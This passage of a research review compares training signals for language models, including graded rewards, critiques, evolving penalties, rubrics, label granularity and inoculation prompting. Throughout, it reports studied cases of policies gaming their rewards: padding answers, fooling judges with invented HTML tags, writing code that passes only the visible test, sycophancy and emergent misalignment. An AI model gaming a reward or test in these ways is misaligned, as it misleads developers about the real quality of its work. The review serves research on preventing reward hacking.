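Viswanathan and colleagues give more direct evidence for coarseness, because they start from the scores of a single reward model. They run that model repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off and measure how much each score varies. They then give the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to tell apart.

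One experiment mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Training on the raw mixture produced heavily stylised answers that followed instructions less well, while training on the grouped scores preserved instruction following. Another experiment trained policies on ordinary prompts with several popular reward models, then tested them on instruction following and maths. Grouped scores were never significantly worse than raw ones and were often much better.

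These results show that removing fine differences can reduce hacking. But the method uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which differences to ignore, and five fixed grades such as "poor" and "excellent" might put their boundaries in worse places.

### Do critiques avoid reward hacking?

Luo and colleagues argue that training on critiques avoids the reward hacking often seen with scalar rewards. In their experiments, conditional training and GRPO reached about the same accuracy in maths, but the judge gave GRPO's answers higher scores. GRPO may therefore have partly trained the model to raise its scores without making its answers more accurate.

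This is weak evidence. GRPO trains directly on the judge's score, so it should score higher. The score also covered overall quality, and GRPO's solutions may have been clearer without being correct more often. When a model hacks a reward, its score usually rises while real quality falls, and the tie in accuracy doesn't show such a fall. Because the baseline shows no clear hacking, the experiment cannot establish that critiques prevent it.

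In theory, conditional training does not prevent gaming either, because the ideal policy depends on how often an answer receives the target critique, whether or not the critique is accurate. Suppose the judge calls a wrong solution "correct and clear" 10% of the time if it is plainly written and 20% of the time if it sounds confident. Conditioning on that critique doubles the ratio of confident wrong solutions to plainly written ones. Each round applies the same reweighting, so five rounds multiply the ratio by 32.

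Luo and colleagues suspect such a feedback loop in the run where target critiques praising concision made the answers shrink. In that loop, the policy writes a short solution, the judge praises it for being short, and training on that pair makes the next solution even shorter. Removing every critique about length from the target pool stopped the shrinking, and answers then grew longer over time, as they often do under GRPO.

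The judge was right in this case, because the answers were concise. The target was flawed because it didn't specify how much concision was enough. A numeric bonus for brevity would have the same flaw, so this failure isn't specific to verbal feedback, but it does show that critiques need as much care as rewards.

### Penalties written in words

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use words to correct a numeric reward during training. Their method, Dynalize, keeps an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and adds a changing list of penalties:

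1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers along with their reward-model scores.
2. It looks for a dubious habit that the reward model seems to favour, and describes the habit in words. One example is asking a patient several questions at once.
3. A smaller model checks every new answer against the current list.
4. Training subtracts 0.5 from an answer's reward for each penalty that applies.

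A penalty is removed from the list once the policy stops triggering it. The policy receives only a number, not the penalties themselves, whereas in inoculation the training prompt names the unwanted behaviour.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They measured real quality with separate benchmarks. "Late" in the table means the average over steps 150 to 200.

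| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell, which is clear overoptimisation. The penalties prevented most of the decline and raised the peak benchmark score. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when another company's model did the grading, the scores late in training were still higher with penalties (4.05) than without (3.59).

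Many of the habits were harmless in a single answer. By the end of training without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the source of the story prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

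A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most replies begin alike. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations with up to four of the policy's replies, so that the reward model's input included the earlier ones. The benchmark score still fell as the reward rose.

They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 training pairs, in which the preferred answer avoided the known habits, to the original set of about 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out data (78.6% compared with 78.5%). The policy learned to exploit it too, mostly through different habits, so fixing the known biases had evidently left others.

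Dynalize does not show that words are harder to game than numbers, because it also adds a second judge and a capable model that searches for problems, and it keeps changing the reward. A run with a fixed list of penalties would show how much changing the reward matters, and a run with a second numeric score would show how much the descriptions matter. The clearest benefit of words is that they let the developer add a new criterion during training without building another reward model. But the method can respond to a habit only after the habit has appeared in the policy's answers.

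### Rubrics and comparisons

Written criteria do not prevent reward hacking if the judge turns them into one score. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a rubric of 13 written criteria for the judge, such as a coherent plot and natural dialogue. In the baseline, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each story a single score.

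That score climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the starting model's stories did not improve consistently. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 before training to 13.6. Some stories also contained stray symbols or non-English text mid-sentence.

Motwani and colleagues then made two changes and tested each separately. In the first, the judge compared stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and the reward was the share of comparisons a story won. In the second, training started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. The table gives the win rate against the starting model on a story-writing benchmark.

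| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Share of comparisons won | 69.6% | 73.9% |

With both changes, the repetition measure fell to 7.5, lower than before training. Most of the gain in win rate came from the comparisons, but for health advice, the gradual introduction of criteria mattered more. With absolute scores, introducing criteria gradually raised the improvement over the starting model from 8.3% to 13.4%, and comparisons added only another 1.2 points. Motwani and colleagues point out that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all side effects, are easier to check than literary ones, so absolute scores are already fairly reliable there.

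These results complicate the case for coarse signals. A single comparison is coarser than a score because it gives only a winner. But it also forces the judge to choose between equally good stories, which by Viswanathan and colleagues' argument should reward spurious differences, yet the comparisons reduced hacking. Motwani and colleagues argue that a fixed score is easier to game because the competing stories in a comparison improve along with the policy. That can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO already measures every score against the group's average. Absolute scores may also have bunched near the maximum, in which case the differences between them would mostly reflect bias and noise.

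### How hard training pushes

The strength of optimisation has the clearest effect, because several experiments varied it while keeping the judge and the form of its grades the same. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge with access to the correct answers graded the policy's solutions to school-level maths problems from 1 to 5. Without a limit on the policy, the judge's grades rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this with the same five grades, as did the paper's own method, which penalises large gradients and led to better final accuracy.

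Chen and colleagues' binary reward needed a similar restraint. It had resisted padding, but with the KL penalty's weight β at 0.001, the policy in one test wrote very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

Longer training also adds optimization pressure. When Motwani and colleagues trained on one story criterion for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. The decline happened because the policy had made the useful improvements first, not because the criterion had become less accurate.

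However, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also prevent learning. Adding a KL penalty to Motwani and colleagues' full method lowered its win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than the starting model. It therefore matters how much a policy really improves under a signal before it starts to exploit that signal.

A coarser signal can extend that range when the differences it removes are mostly spurious, as in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments. Coarseness did not stop models from gaming VeriScore, because padding could still raise an answer above the passing threshold. It also makes a rare false pass on a hard problem especially valuable. Much of the success of Chen and colleagues' binary reward probably comes from its strict definition of a pass and the KL penalty.

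None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving feedback in words instead of numbers. Luo and colleagues changed the update rule along with the form of the feedback, while Dynalize and the rubric judges converted their verbal criteria into numbers before the policy learned from them. A test of which signal is easier to game would have to change only the form of the feedback and run until at least one policy began to game its signal.

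## How does the choice of labels decide which behaviours a model separates?

A policy can learn an unwanted habit even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one are both correct, and the judge labels both "good". Both labels are accurate, but they don't train the policy to favour candour over flattery.

### Answers with the same label keep their odds

The formula for the ideal policy shows what happens to such a pair. In conditional training, the ideal probability of an answer o is π_ref(o|x) · p(c|x,o) / Z. Dividing the formula for a flattering answer F by the one for a candid answer C cancels Z:

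odds of F against C after training = odds before × p(c|x,F) / p(c|x,C)

If the judge is equally likely to give both answers the target label, the last factor is 1 in every round, so the odds stay the same however long training continues.

Equal scalar rewards have the same effect. Applying the same division to the optimum of KL-penalised training gives:

odds after = odds before × exp((r(F) − r(C)) / β)

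For example, suppose the reference model writes a candid correct answer with probability 0.2, a flattering correct answer with 0.4, and a wrong answer with 0.4. The table shows the ideal policy under several signals, with rewards listed in column order.

| Signal | Candid, correct | Flattering, correct | Wrong | Flattering answers per candid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
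| Target label "good" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Rewards 1, 1 and 0, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| Rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, β = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
| Target label "good and candid" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on "good" removes the wrong answers, but it also raises the share of flattering answers from 40% to 67%, because two thirds of the correct answers were flattering. A developer who measured only accuracy would see perfect accuracy and miss the increase in flattery.

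Rewarding candid answers with 1 and flattering ones with 0.8 makes flattery less common relative to candour, even though nobody names flattery. With β at 1 the effect is weak, and flattery still grows to 49% of all answers because wrong answers fall further relative to candour. A smaller β widens the gap between candour and flattery.

The numerical score helps here only because the judge took off 0.2 for flattery. A judge using verbal labels could produce the same policy by calling candid answers "good" every time, flattering ones 82% of the time and wrong ones 37% of the time. If a candid but rambling answer also scored 0.8, training would not change its odds relative to the flattering one.

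Real training can shift the odds between two equally rated answers towards the more common one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without a KL penalty, a right/wrong reward gives the same value to every policy that writes only right answers, including one that always repeats the same answer. A simple policy might have one adjustable score per answer, which training changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward in the example is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The candid answer's score rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the flattering answer's by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the odds shift towards the flattering answer.

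A KL penalty removes this problem in theory. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model restricted to passing answers, with their relative odds intact. Dymetman argues that a real policy usually cannot represent that distribution, and that memorising a few passing answers is easier. In a toy experiment, a model generated three-token sequences, which passed if the first and last tokens matched. Each token depended only on the previous one, so the model could not reproduce the right odds among the nine passing sequences. The ideal policy would have given about 49% of its probability to the six passing sequences that contain two different tokens. With β at 0.2, the model instead put 97% on the three that repeat a single token, and with β at 0.1 it put 97% on just one of those three.

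A language model is much less limited than this toy model, so the collapse may be milder. But a collapse in the same direction is a concern for any behaviour that is rare in the reference model and shares a label with a common one.

### How many labels, and on how many axes?

The answers a label selects depend on which other labels the judge could have chosen. If "good" covers both candid and flattering correct answers, the developer can separate them by splitting the label, without changing the target word. When the judge must choose between "good", "good but flattering" and "wrong", "good" goes only to candid correct answers, and conditioning on it isolates them.

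Fewer answers earn a narrower label. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 answers are good, but only 200 are good and candid. The bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore gives an imperfectly trained policy a guarantee three times weaker for the narrower label. The policy also has to move further from the reference model. If a judge always applies a label correctly, the KL distance is the negative natural logarithm of the share of answers that earn it, which is 0.51 for "good" and 1.61 for "good and candid".

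Candour and correctness also need separate judgments. If half of the candid answers were wrong, a policy conditioned on "candid" alone would be wrong half of the time. The developer needs to include both judgments in the prompt, either as a compound label or as a list such as "correct: yes, candid: yes".

Each added yes/no axis doubles the number of label combinations. Five axes make 32, so 1,000 answers provide about 31 examples of each combination on average, and the rarest may have none. A list of separate labels lets the model reuse what it learned about each one, though it may still not generalise to a combination absent from the data.

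Each new axis also depends on how well the judge can assess it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for grading with written criteria. By default, the judge assesses each criterion in a separate call, because a judge that considers several qualities at once tends to let one influence the others. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the framework on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations that included deliberate conflicts, such as answers that were factually wrong but sounded natural.

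The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label in 87% of cases for factual accuracy, which is a yes/no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, it chose the exact level in only 38–58% of cases but came within one level in 85–93%. An exact match is harder with more levels to choose from, and the set had only one yes/no criterion, so these figures do not show that yes/no labels are more reliable. The judge also ranked answers fairly well on the ordered criteria.

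The judge failed more seriously on length, recognising 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. If it labelled all the other overlong answers appropriate and made no errors on answers of the right length, conditioning on "appropriate length" would reduce the odds of an overlong answer by only 14%. Adding a label for a behaviour achieves little if the judge rarely notices the behaviour.

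How often graders agree also depends on the kind of criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports, the models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth.

### Turning comments into yes/no principles

A developer can take the axes from what annotators write instead of choosing them in advance. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia did this with a dataset of 40,821 prompts. Each prompt had two answers, each with up to three written comments from different annotators. A language model converted the comments into *principles*, each with a verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". It also had to quote the part of the comment that supported each verdict.

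The researchers chose yes/no verdicts because people disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4, and the difference between "concise" and "very concise" is even less clear. For the same reason, they discarded the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partially. They also dropped "helpfulness", because annotators used it as an overall grade.

The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar, with "accuracy" and "correctness" counting as a match. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging the annotators' versions left 33,000, with 1,414 distinct names. Three volunteers then checked 126 of them, and their majority view matched the extracted verdict in 88.9% of cases.

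The filter protects against one person's idiosyncrasies, but it also affects which labels remain in the data. If only one annotator in three complains that an answer flatters the user, the filter removes the complaint. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common principles. A model is least likely to learn to separate good behaviour from faults that few people notice.

Wang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to judge, with a "yes" or "no", whether an answer to a prompt satisfies a given principle. The reward is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If those are the only two possible outputs, a 90% chance of "yes" gives a reward of 2.2. The principle's wording determines which quality the reward measures, but the reward is still a single number. The table compares this model with others trained on the same or similar prompts and answers.

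| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, overall preference | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes/no, trained on many principles, always tested on "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes/no, trained on many principles, with a principle chosen for each test category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The full method beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. However, the researchers gave the full method a suitable principle for each category of test, and gave the Bradley-Terry model none. On JudgeBench, using a single fixed principle instead removes 5.4 of the 7.4 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from supplying the right principle at the time of judgment. Training on many principles seems to provide a separate benefit on RM-Bench, but not on JudgeBench.

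RM-Bench's difficulty levels give the clearest evidence that named principles separate behaviours. On the hard level, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the full method was right in 80.5% of cases and the Bradley-Terry model in 64.2%. On the easy level, where style favours the better answer, the Bradley-Terry model did better, with 89.2% to the full method's 85.5%. An overall preference combines polish with accuracy, much as the label "good" combines flattery with candour. Asking about accuracy separates it from polish.

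A version that reasons before giving its verdict scored higher on both benchmarks, with 86.2% and 81.4%. But on a third test, PrincipleBench, which includes principles such as clarity and lack of repetition, it scored 83.8%, compared with 91.6% for the version without reasoning and 89.5% for Bradley-Terry. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because their earlier training rewarded it. In that case, the judge would be grading correctness even when the prompt specifies another principle.

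GRPO training of Qwen3-32B with the reasoning version as the reward raised the policy's score from 44.0% to 55.6% on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2, from 67.6 to 70.3 on WildBench, and from 9.38 to 9.50 on MT-Bench. The large gain on Arena Hard put the model ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini, at 50.0%, and close to DeepSeek R1, at 57.4%. But no matching run used a Bradley-Terry reward or a single fixed principle, so it is unclear how much the named principles contributed.

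The policy's input never included the principles during training. A user therefore can't get candour from this model by putting that principle in the prompt, as they might with a conditionally trained model. Each training prompt was also paired with its own principle, so training on a prompt graded for accuracy was not intended to affect flattery.

### When the judge ignores the wording

All of this assumes that the judge follows the label's definition. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and answers from two models, Gemma and Llama. Another model rewrote each criterion to require the opposite, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether the same answer satisfied each version.

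If the judge had followed the wording, its verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. The judge decided that the answer violated both versions in 82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of Llama's, and that it satisfied both in only 0.8% and 3.1%.

This pattern suggests that the judge outputs "violates" by default, but some of these verdicts may be correct. The researchers checked by hand that the criteria had opposite meanings, but an answer can still violate both criteria in such a pair. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both a criterion that requires the correct dose and one that requires a wrong dose. The judge is also a small model from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current judges.

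A second experiment avoids some of these problems by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and got both wrong in 17.8%.

A policy could learn little from such a judge, which accepted 59.4% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 39.6% of those meant to violate it. Conditioning on "satisfies" would therefore multiply the odds of the right kind of answer by only 59.4/39.6, or 1.5. If candour were the criterion in the earlier example, the policy would go from 2 flattering answers per candid one to 1.3, whereas a perfect judge would reduce the flattering answers to zero.

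Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion's text, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80–88%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy is harmless, because demanding criteria are harder to satisfy and a classifier can learn to recognise them. But words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as violated, so negative phrasing may itself encourage a negative verdict. Changing only the phrasing of each criterion would test this.

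### Words with a meaning and invented tokens

A developer must also choose between ordinary words, which already mean something to the model, and new tokens. The best evidence on what ordinary words add comes from pretraining with labels for a text's source instead of its quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then trained without the addresses. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens.

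The addresses raised average accuracy on ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%, as much as training on 50% more text did. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7%. The labels evidently helped by marking which documents belonged together, and they did not need to be meaningful to do that.

A label's meaning matters when someone uses it to steer the model. Gao and colleagues put "www.factquizmaster.com", a site they had made up, before one set of science questions. Invented addresses like this, one for each test, raised the average score of a model trained with site addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, but barely changed the score of a model with ordinary training. The model had to work out from the words in the address what such a site would contain. A random string could stand for a site in the training data, but the model would not understand a newly invented one. Similarly, a policy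 trained with "good" and "candid" might respond sensibly to "frank", while a policy trained with two new symbols could not.

Familiar words also bring associations that the developer may not want. On a commonsense test without worked examples, the model scored 54.7% with no web address, 60.9% with a real trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan address lowered accuracy on all four tests in this experiment. A developer who chose that label for its informal tone would also get more wrong answers.

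Quality labels can have similar side effects. The label "high" made Cui and colleagues' model choose longer function names, and ALT's digit strings may have worked poorly because even the best one began with "harmful". The label "candid" might also make a model blunt, because candour and bluntness often go together in ordinary text.

Invented tokens lack the associations that ordinary words carry, but they can pick up others from the training data. If the candid answers happen to be shorter, the model will also learn to associate a new token for candour with brevity. The same can happen with an ordinary word, but what the model already learned about the word may partly prevent it.

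### Do finer labels teach finer distinctions?

A coarse label might stop a model from learning to distinguish behaviours that share that label. Most of the controlled research on this concerns image classifiers, which predict a label from an input. Reward models and judges do the same, so the findings apply more directly to them than to a policy.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show that the loss for predicting fine labels splits into two parts:

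fine loss = coarse loss + loss within the coarse class

Suppose the correct label for an answer is "good and candid", and a judge gives that label a probability of 0.3, "good but flattering" 0.5 and "wrong" 0.2. The loss on these fine labels is −log 0.3, or 1.20. The loss on the coarse label "good", which covers the first two, is −log 0.8, or 0.22. The difference of 0.98 is the penalty for confusing candour with flattery. Training on the coarse label removes that penalty, so it does not correct the confusion.

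Training on finer labels can help or hurt a model's accuracy on a coarser task. Pirovano and colleagues grouped eight image classes into two broad ones and trained small networks on either the eight labels or the two. Fine labels usually gave better accuracy on the broad classes when data were scarce, but coarse labels did better with more data. Fine labels helped most when the boundaries between the fine classes also separated the broad classes. They could lower accuracy when they required distinctions that were irrelevant to the broad task.

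By this reasoning, teaching a reward model to recognise flattery might not make it better at recognising correct answers. However, the trend partly reversed in AlexNet, a larger network with many parameters per example. Language models have far more parameters, so the point at which coarse labels become better may not apply to them.

*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, a theoretical paper from 2023, proves for a simplified network that training on easy examples with coarse labels, which merge finer classes, makes it virtually impossible to learn the finer features. The features that a whole class shares are enough to classify those examples. Coarse labels therefore hurt performance on rare, hard examples that lack the shared features. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) describes a similar mechanism, in which overly simple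 labels lead to overly simple representations. An earlier experimental paper, *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), argues that fine labels help less as the number of coarse classes grows, because distinguishing many coarse classes already requires many features.

Networks trained on real images keep finer distinctions than this theory implies. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a standard image dataset into five unrelated pairs, such as cats with ships. The internal representations of a network trained on these five labels formed five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller ones. An automatic method recovered the ten original classes from these smaller clusters with over 93% accuracy. Both findings could hold if coarse labels leave the finer differences small but still detectable.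 Cats and ships look very different, though, so the difference between candour and flattery may not survive as well.

Merging flattery and candour under the label "good" affects a policy in conditional training less than it affects a classifier. The policy learns to predict the whole text of each answer, so it has to model flattering phrases whatever the label is. It can probably still tell flattery from candour, and the main loss is that the label can't be used to request one without the other.

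Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested coarse and fine quality labels directly in *Beyond URLs*. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Each document's label came from a single quality score, which the researchers either rounded to 3, 4 or 5 or kept as a two-digit number. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests.

| Position of the label | Rounded score | Two-digit score |
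|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| After the document | 47.1% | 46.8% |

Ordinary training gave 46.7%. When the label came before the document, as in conditional training, only the finer score helped. When the label came after, the model had to predict it, much as a judge does, and the coarser score did better. Fan and colleagues suggest that training focused too much on predicting the exact number. The model's representations did contain slightly more information about quality and less about the topic.

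The evidence for this reversal is thin. With the label before the document, about two thirds of the finer score's lead comes from one commonsense test. With the label after it, the coarser score's lead comes entirely from a test of social reasoning, and the two scores are level on the other eight tests. The researchers also left the label slot empty during testing, so their results measure what the model learned from the labels, not how well a finer label would separate one kind of answer from another.

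## What happens when bad behaviour is named in the training prompt?

A developer may know about a fault in the training answers but be unable to remove it. If every program in a dataset cheats to pass its test, for example, removing the cheating programs would leave no data. *Inoculation prompting* keeps the answers but adds an instruction to the prompts that asks for the fault, such as an instruction to write code that works only on the visible test case. The policy learns to cheat when asked. When the developer leaves the instruction out in normal use, the policy cheats less than it would after ordinary training.

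A low scalar reward can also discourage cheating, but it doesn't identify the cheat. Inoculation doesn't require scoring answers, but the developer has to know the fault in advance and describe it.

Conditional training keeps a good label in the prompt after training, as Korbak and colleagues did with their good marker. Inoculation uses no label after training, so the formula for the ideal policy doesn't predict how the policy will behave in normal use.

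### Learning one trait out of two

Two teams tested the idea at the same time and published it under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on maths solutions written in Spanish and all in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem, then tested the models on ordinary chat requests without that sentence.

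They suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. Suppose the model would answer a problem in Spanish 1% of the time. The choice of language adds −log 0.01, or 4.6, to the loss on a Spanish answer. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the language adds only 0.05, so training barely pushes the model further toward Spanish. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

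The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B when the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

| Trait named in training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capital letters | 0% | 96% |

The separation is striking because no training answer was in English capitals or in ordinary Spanish. It is also fragile, since without the words "Be concise" the model inoculated against Spanish answered in English capitals only 35% of the time.

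Tan and colleagues then studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics too. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this in GPT-4.1 on three datasets. One dataset contained no harmful answers, only odd preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt reduced the broad malice it described, but the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

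*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% of answers to 0.2–0.3%.

### Why stronger requests work better

*Inoculation Prompting*, by the other team (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), examines how to choose the instructions. The team measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it kept the model from learning that behaviour when used in training. The last column gives the correlation between these two measurements.

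| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python solutions | passing only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews with ratings | rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Greatest-common-divisor problems | agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | harassment | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

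In each setting, instructions that named the behaviour generally worked much better than unrelated ones, such as a request not to write C#. With two of the four instructions tested, Qwen 2 7B wrote more correct programs after training than before, although every program in the training data cheated. The model could still learn syntax and how to follow instructions from those programs.

Wichers and colleagues explain the correlations with a simple formula:

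change in the trait without the instruction = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction brings out before training)

The constant k measures how well training under the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for sycophancy, the untrained model scores 10, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises the model to 90. If an instruction already brings the untrained model to 70, training adds only 20 and the model ends at 30 in normal use. If the instruction brings it to 95, training subtracts 5 and the model ends at 5. A participant in the project proposes the same explanation in a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, saying that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data.

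In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, covering 32 combinations of trait, training data and instruction, k was consistently close to 1. The formula also predicts when inoculation will block something useful. When the training prompt asked for brief answers, the model didn't learn brevity, but it still learned to be playful, as intended, almost as well. Asking for playful answers also kept it from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

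The rule has exceptions. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, yet they protected it against learning to cheat. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Tan and colleagues similarly found that "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

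### How much of the effect comes from the words?

Tan and colleagues compared an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code with a placebo that had nearly the same wording but mentioned only writing code. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string reduced emergent misalignment. A prompt can also work through a meaning the model has newly learned. After the researchers taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob." inoculated it against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did.

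In one experiment, whether the training prompt mentioned owls mattered more than what the prompt meant. Training a model on number lists from another model with a preference for owls raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this increase, but one about loving birds did not.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant prompts can work too. They repeated seven set-ups from the two founding papers and added runs with irrelevant training prompts, such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise. In most of the set-ups, at least one of these prompts suppressed some learned trait. In the Spanish experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalise better.

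Their explanation is that a model can tie everything it learns to any fixed pattern in the training prompts, and show less of what it learned when that pattern is absent. An irrelevant sentence appears with both wanted and unwanted traits, much as the label "good" was applied to both candid and flattering answers, so nothing about it would lead training to suppress only the unwanted trait. Real inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait too.

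Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases usually restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also restored the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke still attribute most of the effect to the prompt's meaning when the method works well, but they can't say how large the rest is. Each of their data points comes from one training run. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports their main point, since prompts that asked for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

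If every training example carries the instruction, no example shows the model how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds such examples with *stratified inoculation*. This method needs a small set of clean answers, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Clean answers were 5% of the original data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training data. Each clean answer came with one of many prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, including neutral prompts, irrelevant ones and some that forbade it. All other answers kept the inoculation prompt.

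Across six pairs of traits, models trained with the stratified version showed the unwanted trait unprompted less often than models trained with plain inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean answers explains only part of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated those answers just as often but gave them the inoculation prompt too, the results were better than with plain inoculation but worse than with the stratified version.

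When faulty answers were mistakenly sorted as clean and used in training without the inoculation prompt, the unwanted trait became much more common. Using the prompt with clean answers did little harm, so developers should treat doubtful answers as faulty.

Inoculation can also work without words. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. They then discard the first.

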